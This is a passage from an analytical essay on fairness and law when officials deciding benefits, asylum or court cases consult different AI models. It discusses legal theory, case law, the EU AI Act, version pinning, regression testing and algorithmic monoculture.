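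Caseworkers still ignored much good advice. On hard questions, those who saw only correct suggestions averaged just 65 percent correct, compared with 22 percent for those without suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues treat this as a problem, since clients would receive better guidance if caseworkers trusted an accurate chatbot more. But if an agency persuaded its staff to follow their models more closely, disagreements between those models would also have more effect on staff decisions. Greater trust would improve both accuracy and consistency only if the models were accurate and agreed with each other.

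Advice can affect decisions only if officials keep asking for it. In a 14-week trial of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, described in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, use tended to decline. In Pakistan, training greatly increased judges' use of a language model. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received an assistant called JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, another received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third took the general course without JudgeGPT. Compared with judges who had no access, those trained to use JudgeGPT sent about 212 more prompts each, while those given JudgeGPT with only the general course sent about 25 more.

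Judges with access to JudgeGPT later wrote opinions that contained more text that detection software classified as AI-generated, but that does not show that the model changed who won. Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for explanations of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already settled the legal conclusion or the output and wanted help writing, editing or formatting it, so a different model would be unlikely to change the result. In another fifth, judges delegated more, for example by asking what the right decision was or having the model write reasons or an order with little guidance.

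A different model seems most likely to change the outcome in those delegated decisions, though a wrong explanation of the law could change it too. The experiment could not measure either effect, because every judge with access used the same assistant. Courts where more judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved more cases, and the share of decisions that people appealed did not rise. But a litigant who lost because of the model's answer could not have known that another model might have answered differently, so appeals are a poor measure of this harm.

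## When a difference between models is unfair or unlawful

Suppose the warehouse worker who was refused benefit learns that a colleague with an identical file received it, and that the two caseworkers had asked different models. The worker will probably feel cheated. Whether the office acted unfairly depends partly on whether there was a legally right answer, and is a separate question from whether a court would intervene.

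### What makes two claims alike

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought equal treatment was central to justice. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he writes that a parent who is cruel to a child does wrong, but that people would call the cruelty unjust only if, say, the parent punished one child more severely than others for the same fault. Hart adds that "treat like cases alike" is an empty formula until someone decides which similarities matter. A murderer's red hair is irrelevant to his punishment, but it would be unjust to punish the insane in the same way as the sane.

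People can disagree deeply about which similarities between cases a legislature should recognise, but an official applying an existing law has an easier task because the law determines which ones matter. Under unemployment law, the reason a person resigned is relevant and the caseworker's choice of software is not, so the two warehouse workers are alike in every way that matters. They are alike even if competent lawyers disagree about whether losing a third of one's hours is good cause for resigning.

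The example fits Hart's account less well in another respect. For Hart, officials apply a law justly when they apply the same general rule without "prejudice, interest, or caprice". Neither caseworker showed any of these, since each asked a model, read a reasoned answer and followed it. If there was an injustice, it came from how the office as a whole handled the two claims.

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike is superfluous as well as incomplete. To use it, an official needs a rule that identifies which people are alike and how to treat them, and can then apply that rule to each person separately. If a one-third cut is good cause, the refused worker had a right to benefit and would have been wronged even if nobody else had claimed. If it is not, the refusal was correct, and the colleague was paid by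 mistake, which does not entitle anyone else to payment.

Westen's argument is persuasive when the law has a clear answer. It also suggests that a worker with a plainly valid claim can appeal on the ground that the refusal was wrong, without evidence about a colleague's file or anyone's software.

The comparison can still be useful as evidence. In *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert* (2013), Avraham and Statman imagine that Adam and Eve have the same record, but Adam receives the punishment they both deserve and Eve receives a lighter one. They argue that this is disturbing mainly because such inequality often expresses disrespect for the person treated more harshly, and also because it casts doubt on whether Adam got what he deserved. An accidental difference between models expresses little disrespect, since nobody decided that one worker mattered less, but it does cast doubt on the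 result. If an equally accurate model reached the opposite answer on the same file, the refused worker has good reason to ask for a second look.

### When either answer was permissible

Westen's argument is weaker when the law allows either answer, because no one is then entitled to one particular result. *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (Marmor 2004) is mainly about such cases. In one example, a court sentences an armed robber to 10 years in prison, and another court sentences a second robber to 12 for a practically identical crime. Any sentence from 8 to 12 years would have been proportionate. The second robber cannot complain that 12 years is too harsh in itself, but might complain that it is more than the first robber got.

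Marmor finds two reasons to support this complaint and considers neither very strong. The first is that uniform sentences would reassure people that the judge was not biased against them. But published reasons and appeals may do this better, and a biased judge can usually find some difference between two cases. The second is that uniformity makes decisions more predictable. Marmor thinks predictability matters in tax law, because people should be able to calculate the cost of lawful activities in advance, but that robbers have no similar claim to know their exact sentence.

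Predictability also has drawbacks. Suppose a court must choose between economic efficiency and environmental protection, and neither choice is better overall. If later courts must follow its decision, they cannot try the other choice and learn from the effects, or respond to communities with different preferences. Marmor calls his own conclusion "very inconclusive".

Marmor's arguments favour uniformity more clearly for the warehouse workers than for the robbers. Resigning is lawful, and a worker considering it needs to know whether they will receive benefit, much as a taxpayer needs to know the tax. The case for experimenting is also weak here. Marmor notes that judicial experiments are pointless unless someone can monitor their effects, and few offices record which model advised on which claim. Nor does a caseworker's choice of model reflect the preferences of a local community.

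Simons (2016) is more sympathetic to such complaints in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*. A comparative injustice depends on how other people were treated, while a noncomparative one depends only on what the person was due. Suppose a judge may impose any sentence from five to ten years, and gives five years to one offender and ten to another who played an identical part in the same crime. Both sentences are lawful, but the judge has committed a comparative injustice.

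The two kinds of injustice can require different remedies. If the law entitles an offender to a five-year sentence, the judge has to impose five years. To correct a comparative injustice, the judge can give both offenders the same sentence, anywhere from five to ten years. Similarly, if the law allows either answer on the one-third cut, the office could restore equality by taking away the colleague's benefit, which wouldn't help the refused worker.

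Simons was replying to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who imagined a university that foolishly prefers applicants with glasses. Hellman argued that the policy might violate a right not to be burdened without good reason, but that it still treated applicants as equals. In her view, those with good eyesight were simply unlucky. Simons objects that this is hardly a matter of luck, because the university could foresee the effect and prevent it by repealing the policy.

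The same disagreement arises over software. If a benefits office doesn't know that models differ, the refused worker's loss looks like bad luck. Once the office has tested the models and found that they disagree on 20 claims in 100, it can foresee the effect and do something about it. The complaint is then against the office, not the caseworkers. In Simons's example a single judge sentenced both offenders, whereas each caseworker saw only one of the workers' claims. The complaint is harder to make against two independent judges, because nobody may have had the authority to choose software for both.

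Efforts to make decisions uniform can cause injustice. Hessick (2025) makes this argument in *Equality and Justice* against the late criminal law scholar Dan Markel, who wanted judges to give similar offenders similar punishments for clearly stated reasons. Markel distinguished between discriminatory decisions (based on race, for example), arbitrary ones (based on the defendant's name, for example) and random ones (based on a coin flip, for example). The warehouse workers' case does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Each model gave a relevant reason for its answer, but the choice of which model to use, an irrelevant factor, had already been made.

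Hessick objects that rules written in advance always leave out some differences that matter. If a benefits office ruled that a cut in hours of 25 percent or more is always good cause, it would treat the two warehouse workers alike, but it would also have to pay someone who resigned even though the employer had promised to restore the hours the following week. This is a strong argument against replacing "good cause" with a number, but it doesn't justify differences between models. Hessick values discretion because it lets judges respond to differences between cases, and there were no relevant differences between the two workers.

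### Arbitrary decisions by one office and by many

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision does not by itself wrong the person it affects. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and write mainly about employers and lenders, who are largely free to choose their own criteria.

If "arbitrary" means unpredictable, an applicant who relied on an employer's announced criteria might have a complaint when those criteria change. But Creel and Hellman doubt this, because an employer who realises during interviews that the job needs different skills does not seem to wrong the candidates. If "arbitrary" means unconstrained by rules, they think the charge is unlikely to apply to an algorithm, which gives the same result for the same input. This argument is weaker for language models, whose answers can change between runs.

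They think the most plausible meaning is that the decision does not serve the decider's own aims. A bank that selects borrowers with a poor model will lose money, but it owes rejected applicants no duty to pursue its profits efficiently. They treat the complaint that the bank treated like applicants differently as another form of the same complaint. If two people are equally good borrowers and the bank accepts only one, its model is worse at finding good borrowers than it could be.

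This reasoning does not carry over easily to a benefits office, which has no private aims. Its job is to apply a law that gives certain people a right to payment, and when it refuses one of them, it withholds something it owes. Creel and Hellman allow for this by limiting their argument to areas where nobody has given the decider specific criteria, and they acknowledge that other rights make arbitrariness matter in criminal justice. In a hard case, though, their argument means the refused worker cannot rely on a general right against arbitrary decisions and would have to defend a more specific one, such as a right to equal treatment by the same office.

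Creel and Hellman think the moral position changes when the same arbitrary exclusion recurs across a whole sector. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and follow it, the chance is one in ten. Even employers who buy different products may make the same mistakes, because the developers may have trained their models on similar data. Exclusion from most jobs or loans harms a person so seriously that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion does not provide one.

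They therefore recommend making decisions less uniform. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one always overlooks a good candidate called Juan and the other always overlooks one called Alice. If employers choose between the models at random for each application, neither Juan nor Alice will lose every opportunity.

A person can claim unemployment benefit from only one office, so a refusal that survives any appeal excludes them completely, whether or not other offices use the same model. The argument applies better to someone who deals with several agencies. If the offices for unemployment benefit, housing and disability support all used a model that was strict about missing documents, a person with poor records could lose all three. That person would be better off if the agencies used different models, while the warehouse workers needed their caseworkers to use the same one. These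 interests are compatible if each agency uses one model for all claims of the same kind.

### Whether the difference is a fair lottery

People accept some unequal results because a fair lottery produced them. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* that a lottery is appropriate when it is essential to keep bad reasons out of a decision. A lottery also keeps out good reasons, so Stone supports one only if the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

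The homeless households in St. Louis are a plausible case for a lottery. The city has more applicants than homes, and if several households are equally needy, a draw gives them equal chances and stops an official from favouring a friend. Unemployment benefit is different because the state can pay both warehouse workers.

An accidental choice of software also lacks the features that make a lottery fair. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish randomness that someone deliberately introduces and controls from arbitrariness that nobody controls, and the workers' case is clearly the second kind. Letting caseworkers pick their own chatbots was not meant to keep bad reasons out of decisions, and it does not do so, because a caseworker who dislikes a claimant can keep asking models until one recommends refusal.

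A claimant's odds may also differ from one office to another. Suppose one model's answer on a disputed point favours the claimant and another's does not. If eight of the ten caseworkers in one office use the favourable model, a claimant there has an 80 percent chance of favourable advice. In the next town, where only two of ten use it, the chance is 20 percent.

Some parties may be able to choose the model or prepare for it. A company could name a model in the arbitration clause of its customer contracts. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for Lemon's customers much less often than Claude Opus 4.7, so a company would have an obvious reason to name ChatGPT 5.5. A lawyer who found out which chatbot a judge used could test arguments on it before a hearing, which a claimant without a lawyer would be less likely to do.

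Defenders of AI advice can reply that luck already affects claimants, whose chances often depend on which official receives the file. Samaha (2009) notes in *Randomization in Adjudication* that a judge who settled a case by tossing a coin would be guilty of grave misconduct, yet most courts use a lottery to choose which judge hears a case. Because judges differ in competence and ideology, the lottery effectively randomises the results of some cases.

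Samaha offers three justifications for random assignment, apart from convenience for judges, but none applies well to an accidental choice of software. The first is that excellent judges are scarce and a lottery shares them fairly. A good model is much less scarce, because an office can give every caseworker the same one. The second is that random assignment roughly respects the politics of judicial appointments, but no public appointment process selects a caseworker's chatbot. The third is that random assignment provides a natural experiment on what influences judges. Differences in software could also provide one, but only if offices recorded which model each official used and something close to chance determined which official used which model.

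Some also object to assigning human judges at random. *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* argues that random selection of federal appeals judges may be efficient but is not fair, because the result depends too much on which three judges hear the case. Samaha observes that appeals reduce the role of chance when they go to someone not chosen at random, such as the head of a department or a supreme court whose members all sit together. Appeals could also reduce the effect of differences between models, provided that the appeal body does not simply adopt the answer of the model it uses.

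Officials who consult different models may still differ less than they would on their own, which is a good argument against banning models simply because they give different answers. The refused worker could still complain that the office could easily have removed the remaining difference.

### What a claimant would have to prove

To win a court case based on a difference between models, the refused worker would generally have to show which model and version advised the caseworker, that another model would have answered differently, and that the difference changed the decision. The worker would also need a legal rule that forbids such differences.

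Most offices keep too few records to show which model a caseworker used. Even if the model and prompt were known, a single contrary answer from another model would prove little, because either model might answer differently on the next run. An expert would have to run both models repeatedly, and the developer might have withdrawn the version the caseworker used.

Proving that the answer changed the result for a particular person is harder still. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that caseworkers grant 40 percent of disputed claims when they see the favourable answer and 30 percent when they see the unfavourable one. Of 100 claimants whose caseworkers saw the unfavourable answer, 70 would lose. If the favourable answer never hurts a claimant, 60 of those 70 would have lost anyway, and the other 10 lost because of the model. Each refused claimant therefore has only a one-in-seven chance of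 being among the 10. The claimants might be able to prove as a group that the model caused about ten refusals, but none of them could show that their own refusal was probably one of them.

A claimant can avoid some of these problems by challenging the inconsistent decisions rather than the software. Whether this works depends on how far the law requires officials to be consistent.

### Unexplained inconsistency in US law

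Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An unexplained inconsistency can be enough. In *Independent Petroleum Association of America v. Babbitt* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

A claimant relying on this rule would look for similar claims that the agency had granted and argue that it had not explained the difference. The claimant would not need to know that anyone had used AI. But the same court held in *Vernal Enterprises v. FCC* (2004) that an agency is not bound by staff actions it has not endorsed. Opposite decisions by two junior officials may therefore not count as an inconsistency by the agency.

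A claimant would also have difficulty showing that software caused the difference. Courts normally review only the record that the agency compiled, which might not include an official's private conversation with a chatbot. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have been very reluctant to let parties question officials about how they reached a decision.

Claimants could have a better argument when an agency changes models. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better. If an agency updates its model and the new version's answers go against whoever lacks documents, as Claude Opus 4.8's did in the Lemon disputes, claimants could argue that the agency has changed its policy on the burden of proof without acknowledging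 it. The agency would probably answer that its written policy was the same and that its officials had decided each case individually.

The warehouse workers would have to rely on different law, because US states run unemployment benefits and have their own rules on reviewing agency decisions. The US Constitution applies to state agencies but offers the workers little help. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue her village for demanding a wider strip of her land than it took from her neighbours before connecting her to the water supply. Her claim required the village to have treated her differently on purpose and with no rational basis, and a caseworker who happens to use a different chatbot does not intend to treat anyone differently.

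The Court narrowed such claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), which held that public employees could not bring them against their employer. It reasoned that some decisions necessarily involve discretion, such as a police officer's choice of which driver to stop when many are speeding and the officer can stop only one. The ticketed driver cannot complain merely because the others escaped. A court could take the same view of two caseworkers who used their judgment about good cause.

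### Consistency and rationality in English law

English law has no separate rule that public bodies must treat like cases alike, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). The competition regulator had settled with several companies accused of fixing tobacco prices, and had assured one of them that it would benefit if other companies appealed successfully. When others did, the regulator repaid that company's fine but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without such an assurance.

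The Supreme Court ruled for the regulator. Lord Carnwath reasoned that consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule, and that the question was whether the regulator had acted rationally. The regulator had given the assurance by mistake, and it was rational not to repeat the mistake at public expense. This is close to Westen's view that one person's undeserved payment does not entitle anyone else to the same payment.

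The refused worker would therefore have to show that the decision was irrational. This would be very difficult in a hard case, where a reasonable caseworker could reach either answer. The worker could instead challenge how the agency ran its system, arguing that the agency knew its models disagreed and had no good reason to let chance decide which one advised on a claim. That argument would require evidence of what the agency knew, such as its own test results. Even if the worker proved a legal error, the court would normally have to refuse a remedy if it was highly likely that the result would have been much the same without the error.

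People who are refused benefits in Britain can usually appeal to a tribunal that considers the claim afresh, so they rarely need to argue that the refusal was irrational. The tribunal decides for itself whether the worker had good cause, so it does not need to know which model the caseworker used.

English courts have been more concerned about inconsistency in asylum cases. In *Shirazi v Home Secretary* (2003), the Court of Appeal worried that different tribunals were assessing the same conditions in Iran differently on much the same evidence. The asylum tribunal now issues "country guidance" decisions about conditions in particular countries, and later judges must follow them unless there is good reason not to. If two judges' models gave different answers about the danger to Christian converts in Iran, a guidance decision could settle the question for both judges, though each would still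 have to decide whether the applicant was telling the truth.

### Conflicting decisions and the right to a fair trial

One of the closest real parallels to the warehouse workers is *Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011. The Şahins' son, a soldier, died in a military plane crash in 2001. They sought an additional pension available to families of people killed in the fight against terrorism. Turkey's ordinary administrative courts awarded it to some other families whose relatives had died in the same crash, but the Şahins' claim went to a separate military court, which refused it.

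The European court found no violation of the right to a fair trial, by ten votes to seven. It asked whether there were "profound and long-standing differences" in the case law, whether the country had a way to resolve them, and whether the country had used that method and with what effect. The majority accepted that two independent court systems could reach different conclusions from the same facts if each gave proper reasons.

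Claimants sometimes win under this test. In *Lupeni Greek Catholic Parish v. Romania* (2016), the court found a violation after Romania's highest court, which was supposed to resolve legal uncertainty, had itself given conflicting rulings for years about which law governed disputes over church buildings.

Two conflicting decisions by caseworkers fall far short of this standard. The refused worker would need to show that there was a deep and lasting conflict in court decisions and that the state had failed to deal with it. The worker would not have to prove that software had caused the conflict. But a conflict caused by software might not last long enough, because companies often replace their models, and one pattern of disagreement could replace another before either counted as long-standing.

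### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems directly. It lists certain uses as high-risk, including systems intended to help:

- judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts;
- public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits;
- authorities examine asylum applications, including the reliability of evidence.

The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that only removes names from finished judgments would not be high-risk.

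Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks these systems pose, make them suitably accurate and robust, and design them to record events and allow human oversight. A public authority that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs the authority controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. In many cases, it must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

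None of these duties requires two officials to use the same model or two models to give the same answer. The accuracy requirement applies to each system separately, so two systems could both comply and still give the warehouse workers opposite answers. The Act would help the refused worker mainly by providing evidence. If an official bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not cover what another model would have answered, and keeping logs for six months may not be long enough if an appeal is slow.

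It is less clear how the Act applies when an official uses a personal chatbot account. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its supplier intends it for, and a company might not offer its general chatbot as a tool for deciding cases. Someone who changes a general system's intended purpose to a high-risk one can become subject to the supplier's duties. It is uncertain whether a judge does this by typing one legal question into ChatGPT.

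The timetable is another difficulty for claimants. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but gave public authorities' existing systems until August 2030 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the August 2026 date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A claimant would first have to check which date was in force when the official made the decision.

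### Legal challenges so far

No party in a reported case appears to have challenged a decision on the ground that another official's model would have answered differently. This is weak evidence that such differences have affected no one, since few people could find out that they could bring such a challenge.

The nearest cases concern a single tool that officials applied to everyone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that a judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limitations and not treat its score as decisive. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets. They won after showing that its data and methods were unreliable. The refused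 warehouse worker would have a harder task, because both models might be generally reliable and the worker would need evidence about each.

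## Fixing and disclosing the model

An office can treat the two warehouse workers alike without waiting for a court, by requiring every caseworker to use the same standard model for the same task. To do this, it has to fix the version, settings and prompt, not just name a product. The workers would then receive the same advice, apart from any variation between runs. But any mistake the model makes will affect every claimant with a similar file.

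### What a standard model has to fix

Caseworkers told to "use Claude" can still consult different versions and ask different questions. An office that wants two caseworkers to get the same advice has to hold at least five things constant.

| What to fix | How the workers could get different advice otherwise |
|---|---|
| Version | One caseworker's account has the latest version and the other's does not |
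| Settings | One caseworker allows the model more reasoning before it answers |
| Prompt | One asks whether the cut was good cause, and the other asks whether the worker should have stayed |
| Retrieved documents | The search finds a ruling on reduced hours for only one of them |
| Update date | One team switches to a new version on Monday and another on Friday |

A model's behaviour may change even when its full name does not. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults that Anthropic reported in 2025 in its service for Claude Sonnet 4. One misdirected up to 16 percent of requests, while customers saw the same model name. In their own tests through Claude's website, Chishti and colleagues could record only the visible model name and the time, because the site showed no fixed version identifier.

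An office can watch for unannounced changes to a model by regularly sending it the same few test cases. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 essays while testing 12 models as essay graders. One model failed every check because its supplier had withdrawn access partway through the study. An office that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, although Suzuki's experiment showed that changing the processor can alter some verdicts.

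### The gap between earlier and later claimants

If officials all use a standard model, claimants are treated alike only until the next update. Sunkavalli had models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same company, the two differed in strictness by more than chance would explain. The largest difference was 133 points, so a school that switched between those two versions would have seen its average score fall by that much even if its students wrote as well as before.

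An ordinary accuracy test could miss a difference in strictness. All 12 models' scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. A model can take 100 points off every essay without lowering its correlation with human scores. Such strictness can decide a claimant's case, so an update can lead to different outcomes for similar claimants before and after it, just as a change of supplier can.

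### Testing a new version

An office cannot avoid updates forever, because suppliers withdraw old versions and newer ones may be more accurate. But it can test each new version before any caseworker uses it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of test cases and rerunning it after any change to the model, the prompt, how the software ranks search results, or the underlying documents. The organisation then accepts the change or returns to the old configuration.

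Suppose a benefits office runs 1,000 past claims through both versions, several times each, and takes each version's most common answer:

| | New version grants | New version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version grants | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Old version refuses | 35 | 365 | 400 |
| Total | 595 | 405 | 1,000 |

The number of grants falls by only five, but 75 people get a different answer, so the office should count the reversals in each direction and have experienced officials read the files of the people affected. If 30 of the 40 new refusals concern people without an employer's letter, the update has in effect changed the standard of proof, as the update to Claude seems to have done in the Lemon disputes. The office can then decide what proof the law requires, write that into the prompt and repeat the test.

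*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while making some individual answers worse. No single measure, such as the model's confidence, predicted which answers would get worse across the tasks the paper studied.

The test set also has to be large enough. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes in strictness, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Yes-or-no decisions contain less information than scores, so an office would probably need more cases. If an update reverses one claim in 100, a test of 20 claims has an 82 percent chance of finding no reversals, while a test of 300 has a 5 percent chance. Chishti and colleagues also recommend separate pass marks for different kinds of risk. A benefits office could set one for deadlines and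 another for missing documents, so that improvement on the first does not hide a decline on the second.

Returning to the old version can also cause reversals. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge search results, found that undoing a successful upgrade can worsen more individual answers than the upgrade did. One of its two prompts also led to far more such losses than the other for nearly every family of models, so an office may be able to reduce reversals by choosing its prompt carefully.

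The office must also decide how to handle pending claims. If it uses the new version for every claim decided after 1 July, two people who applied on the same day could get different advice because one file was in the queue longer. It could instead choose the version by the date of the claim, but it would have to run both versions for months, and the supplier might withdraw the old one. A fairer option is to run pending claims through both versions and have an official decide those on which they differ. At the rate in the table, the versions would differ on 150 of 2,000 pending claims.

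The new version would have given officials favourable advice on some claims that the office has already refused. If the old version's advice was legally wrong, the office has good reason to reopen those claims. The case for reopening is weaker if the law allowed either answer, because the next update could reverse the advice again.

### When everyone relies on one model

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, it is called monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that compete to hire the same people and showed that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

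In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm has its own evaluator, who ranks the good candidate first 60 percent of the time. Both firms can also buy an algorithm that ranks her first 70 percent of the time. When an evaluator or the algorithm doesn't rank her first, it is equally likely to rank her second or third. One firm chooses first, and the other then takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

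If the firms use their own evaluators, the first hires the good candidate 60 percent of the time. If the first firm doesn't hire her, the second has a 70 percent chance of doing so: 60 percent because its evaluator ranked her first, and 10 percent because its evaluator ranked her second and the first firm has already hired the top choice. One of the firms therefore hires her 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so one of them hires her only if she is first (70 percent) or second (15 percent), which totals 85 percent. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but together they do worse when both use it, even though it is more accurate than their own evaluators.

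Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit on the loss for a more general version of this model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When firms choose their own sources of advice, the people they hire have at least half the total value of those they would hire with the best combination of sources. The guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and it weakens if the sources are biased.

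*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the paradox to law and warns that a more accurate algorithm could make decisions worse overall if every legal body used it. This warning goes too far for unemployment benefit. The second firm does worse because the first has already taken a candidate, whereas the state can pay both warehouse workers. If caseworkers switch from following a model that is right about 60 claims in 100 to one that is right about 70, they decide 10 more correctly. The article's other warning, that a single system could overlook the same extenuating circumstances everywhere, does apply to benefits.

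### Whether the same people keep losing

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure how far errors fall on the same people. The measure divides the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 10 percent of valid claims. If their errors were independent, all three would refuse 0.1³ of claimants, or one person in 1,000. If all three actually refuse 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

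In experiments with credit and census data, prediction models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though their error rates were nearly identical. The results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model were mixed. In tests on photographs of faces, systems built from scratch had more failures in common than those built on a shared model.

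Four years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined real decisions on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model built for the position then recommended them or did not. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent (0.418⁴). Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, also more than independent decisions would produce.

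Some of this excess may be legitimate, since a weak applicant would do badly with independent evaluators too. The researchers point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms, where rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But its designers had tried to make the applications equally appealing, so the experiment cannot show how much real differences between applicants contribute.

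Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

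The paper also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same model, all would interview the same quarter, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If each firm had instead chosen applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would have got none.

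Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warn that research on whether models share flaws can mistake difficult questions for shared flaws. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and two models each answer 90 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones correctly. Each is right 70 percent of the time overall, and from that rate we would expect both to be right or both wrong on 58 percent of questions by chance. The actual figure will be 66 percent, even if the models have no flaw in common, because both do better on the easy questions.

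When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement shrank sharply and for some pairs of models disappeared. They could not tell whether the models had no shared flaws or the method had hidden them, since a question that similar models all get wrong for the same bad reason also looks difficult. If a claimant received a wrong answer because the case was difficult, another model offers a fresh chance of the right one, but if the models share a flaw, the other model will probably repeat the mistake.

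### The second opinion on appeal

A standard model can also make appeals less useful. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid claims, officials follow it, and every refused claimant appeals to a body that also wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid claims. The share of valid claims refused twice depends on how closely the two sets of errors match. It is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate of both the model and the appeal body, and *r* is the correlation between their errors.

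| Errors on appeal | Correlation with first errors | Valid claims refused twice, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 10 |
| From a different model | 0.21 | 29 |
| From another run of the same model | 0.68 | 71 |
| Identical | 1 | 100 |

The correlation of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and is the average among ten models that grade other models' work. The paper found higher correlations among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. The correlation of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which compared separate runs of the same model on prediction questions. Legal errors may be more or less correlated than these, so the middle rows are only illustrations.

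The table suggests that an appeal body should use a different model from the original decider's, or no model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary training often fails to produce models whose errors differ unless developers aim for it, so an appeal body would have to test whether its model's errors differ from those of the first. Using a different model on appeal need not make treatment unequal, as long as every claimant can appeal and every appeal goes to the same second model.

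### Influence over outcomes

Whoever chooses the standard model can influence thousands of decisions. A government that wanted to spend less on benefits could pick the stricter of two equally accurate models and defend the choice on technical grounds, without asking the legislature to change the law. It could also make the prompt slightly more demanding. The supplier has similar power, because an update for its commercial customers could change who receives benefits. One company can also serve much of a government. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from the hiring company HireVue.

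The danger is greatest in courts that hear claims against the state. If the ministry that refused a benefit also selects the model that judges consult on appeal, one party to the case has chosen the source of the judge's advice. A court could reduce the risk by choosing its own model and publishing the prompt, test results and number of reversals in each direction after every update.

### Finding and correcting a shared error

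Defenders of a standard model can reply that a uniform error is easier to find and correct than scattered ones. Suppose the model wrongly rejects screenshots of work schedules as proof of reduced hours, and 300 people lose their claims in a year. Once the office learns of the problem, it can search its records for all 300, correct the prompt, rerun the claims and pay the people it owes. If its caseworkers had used a dozen private chatbots, it would not know which claims to check.

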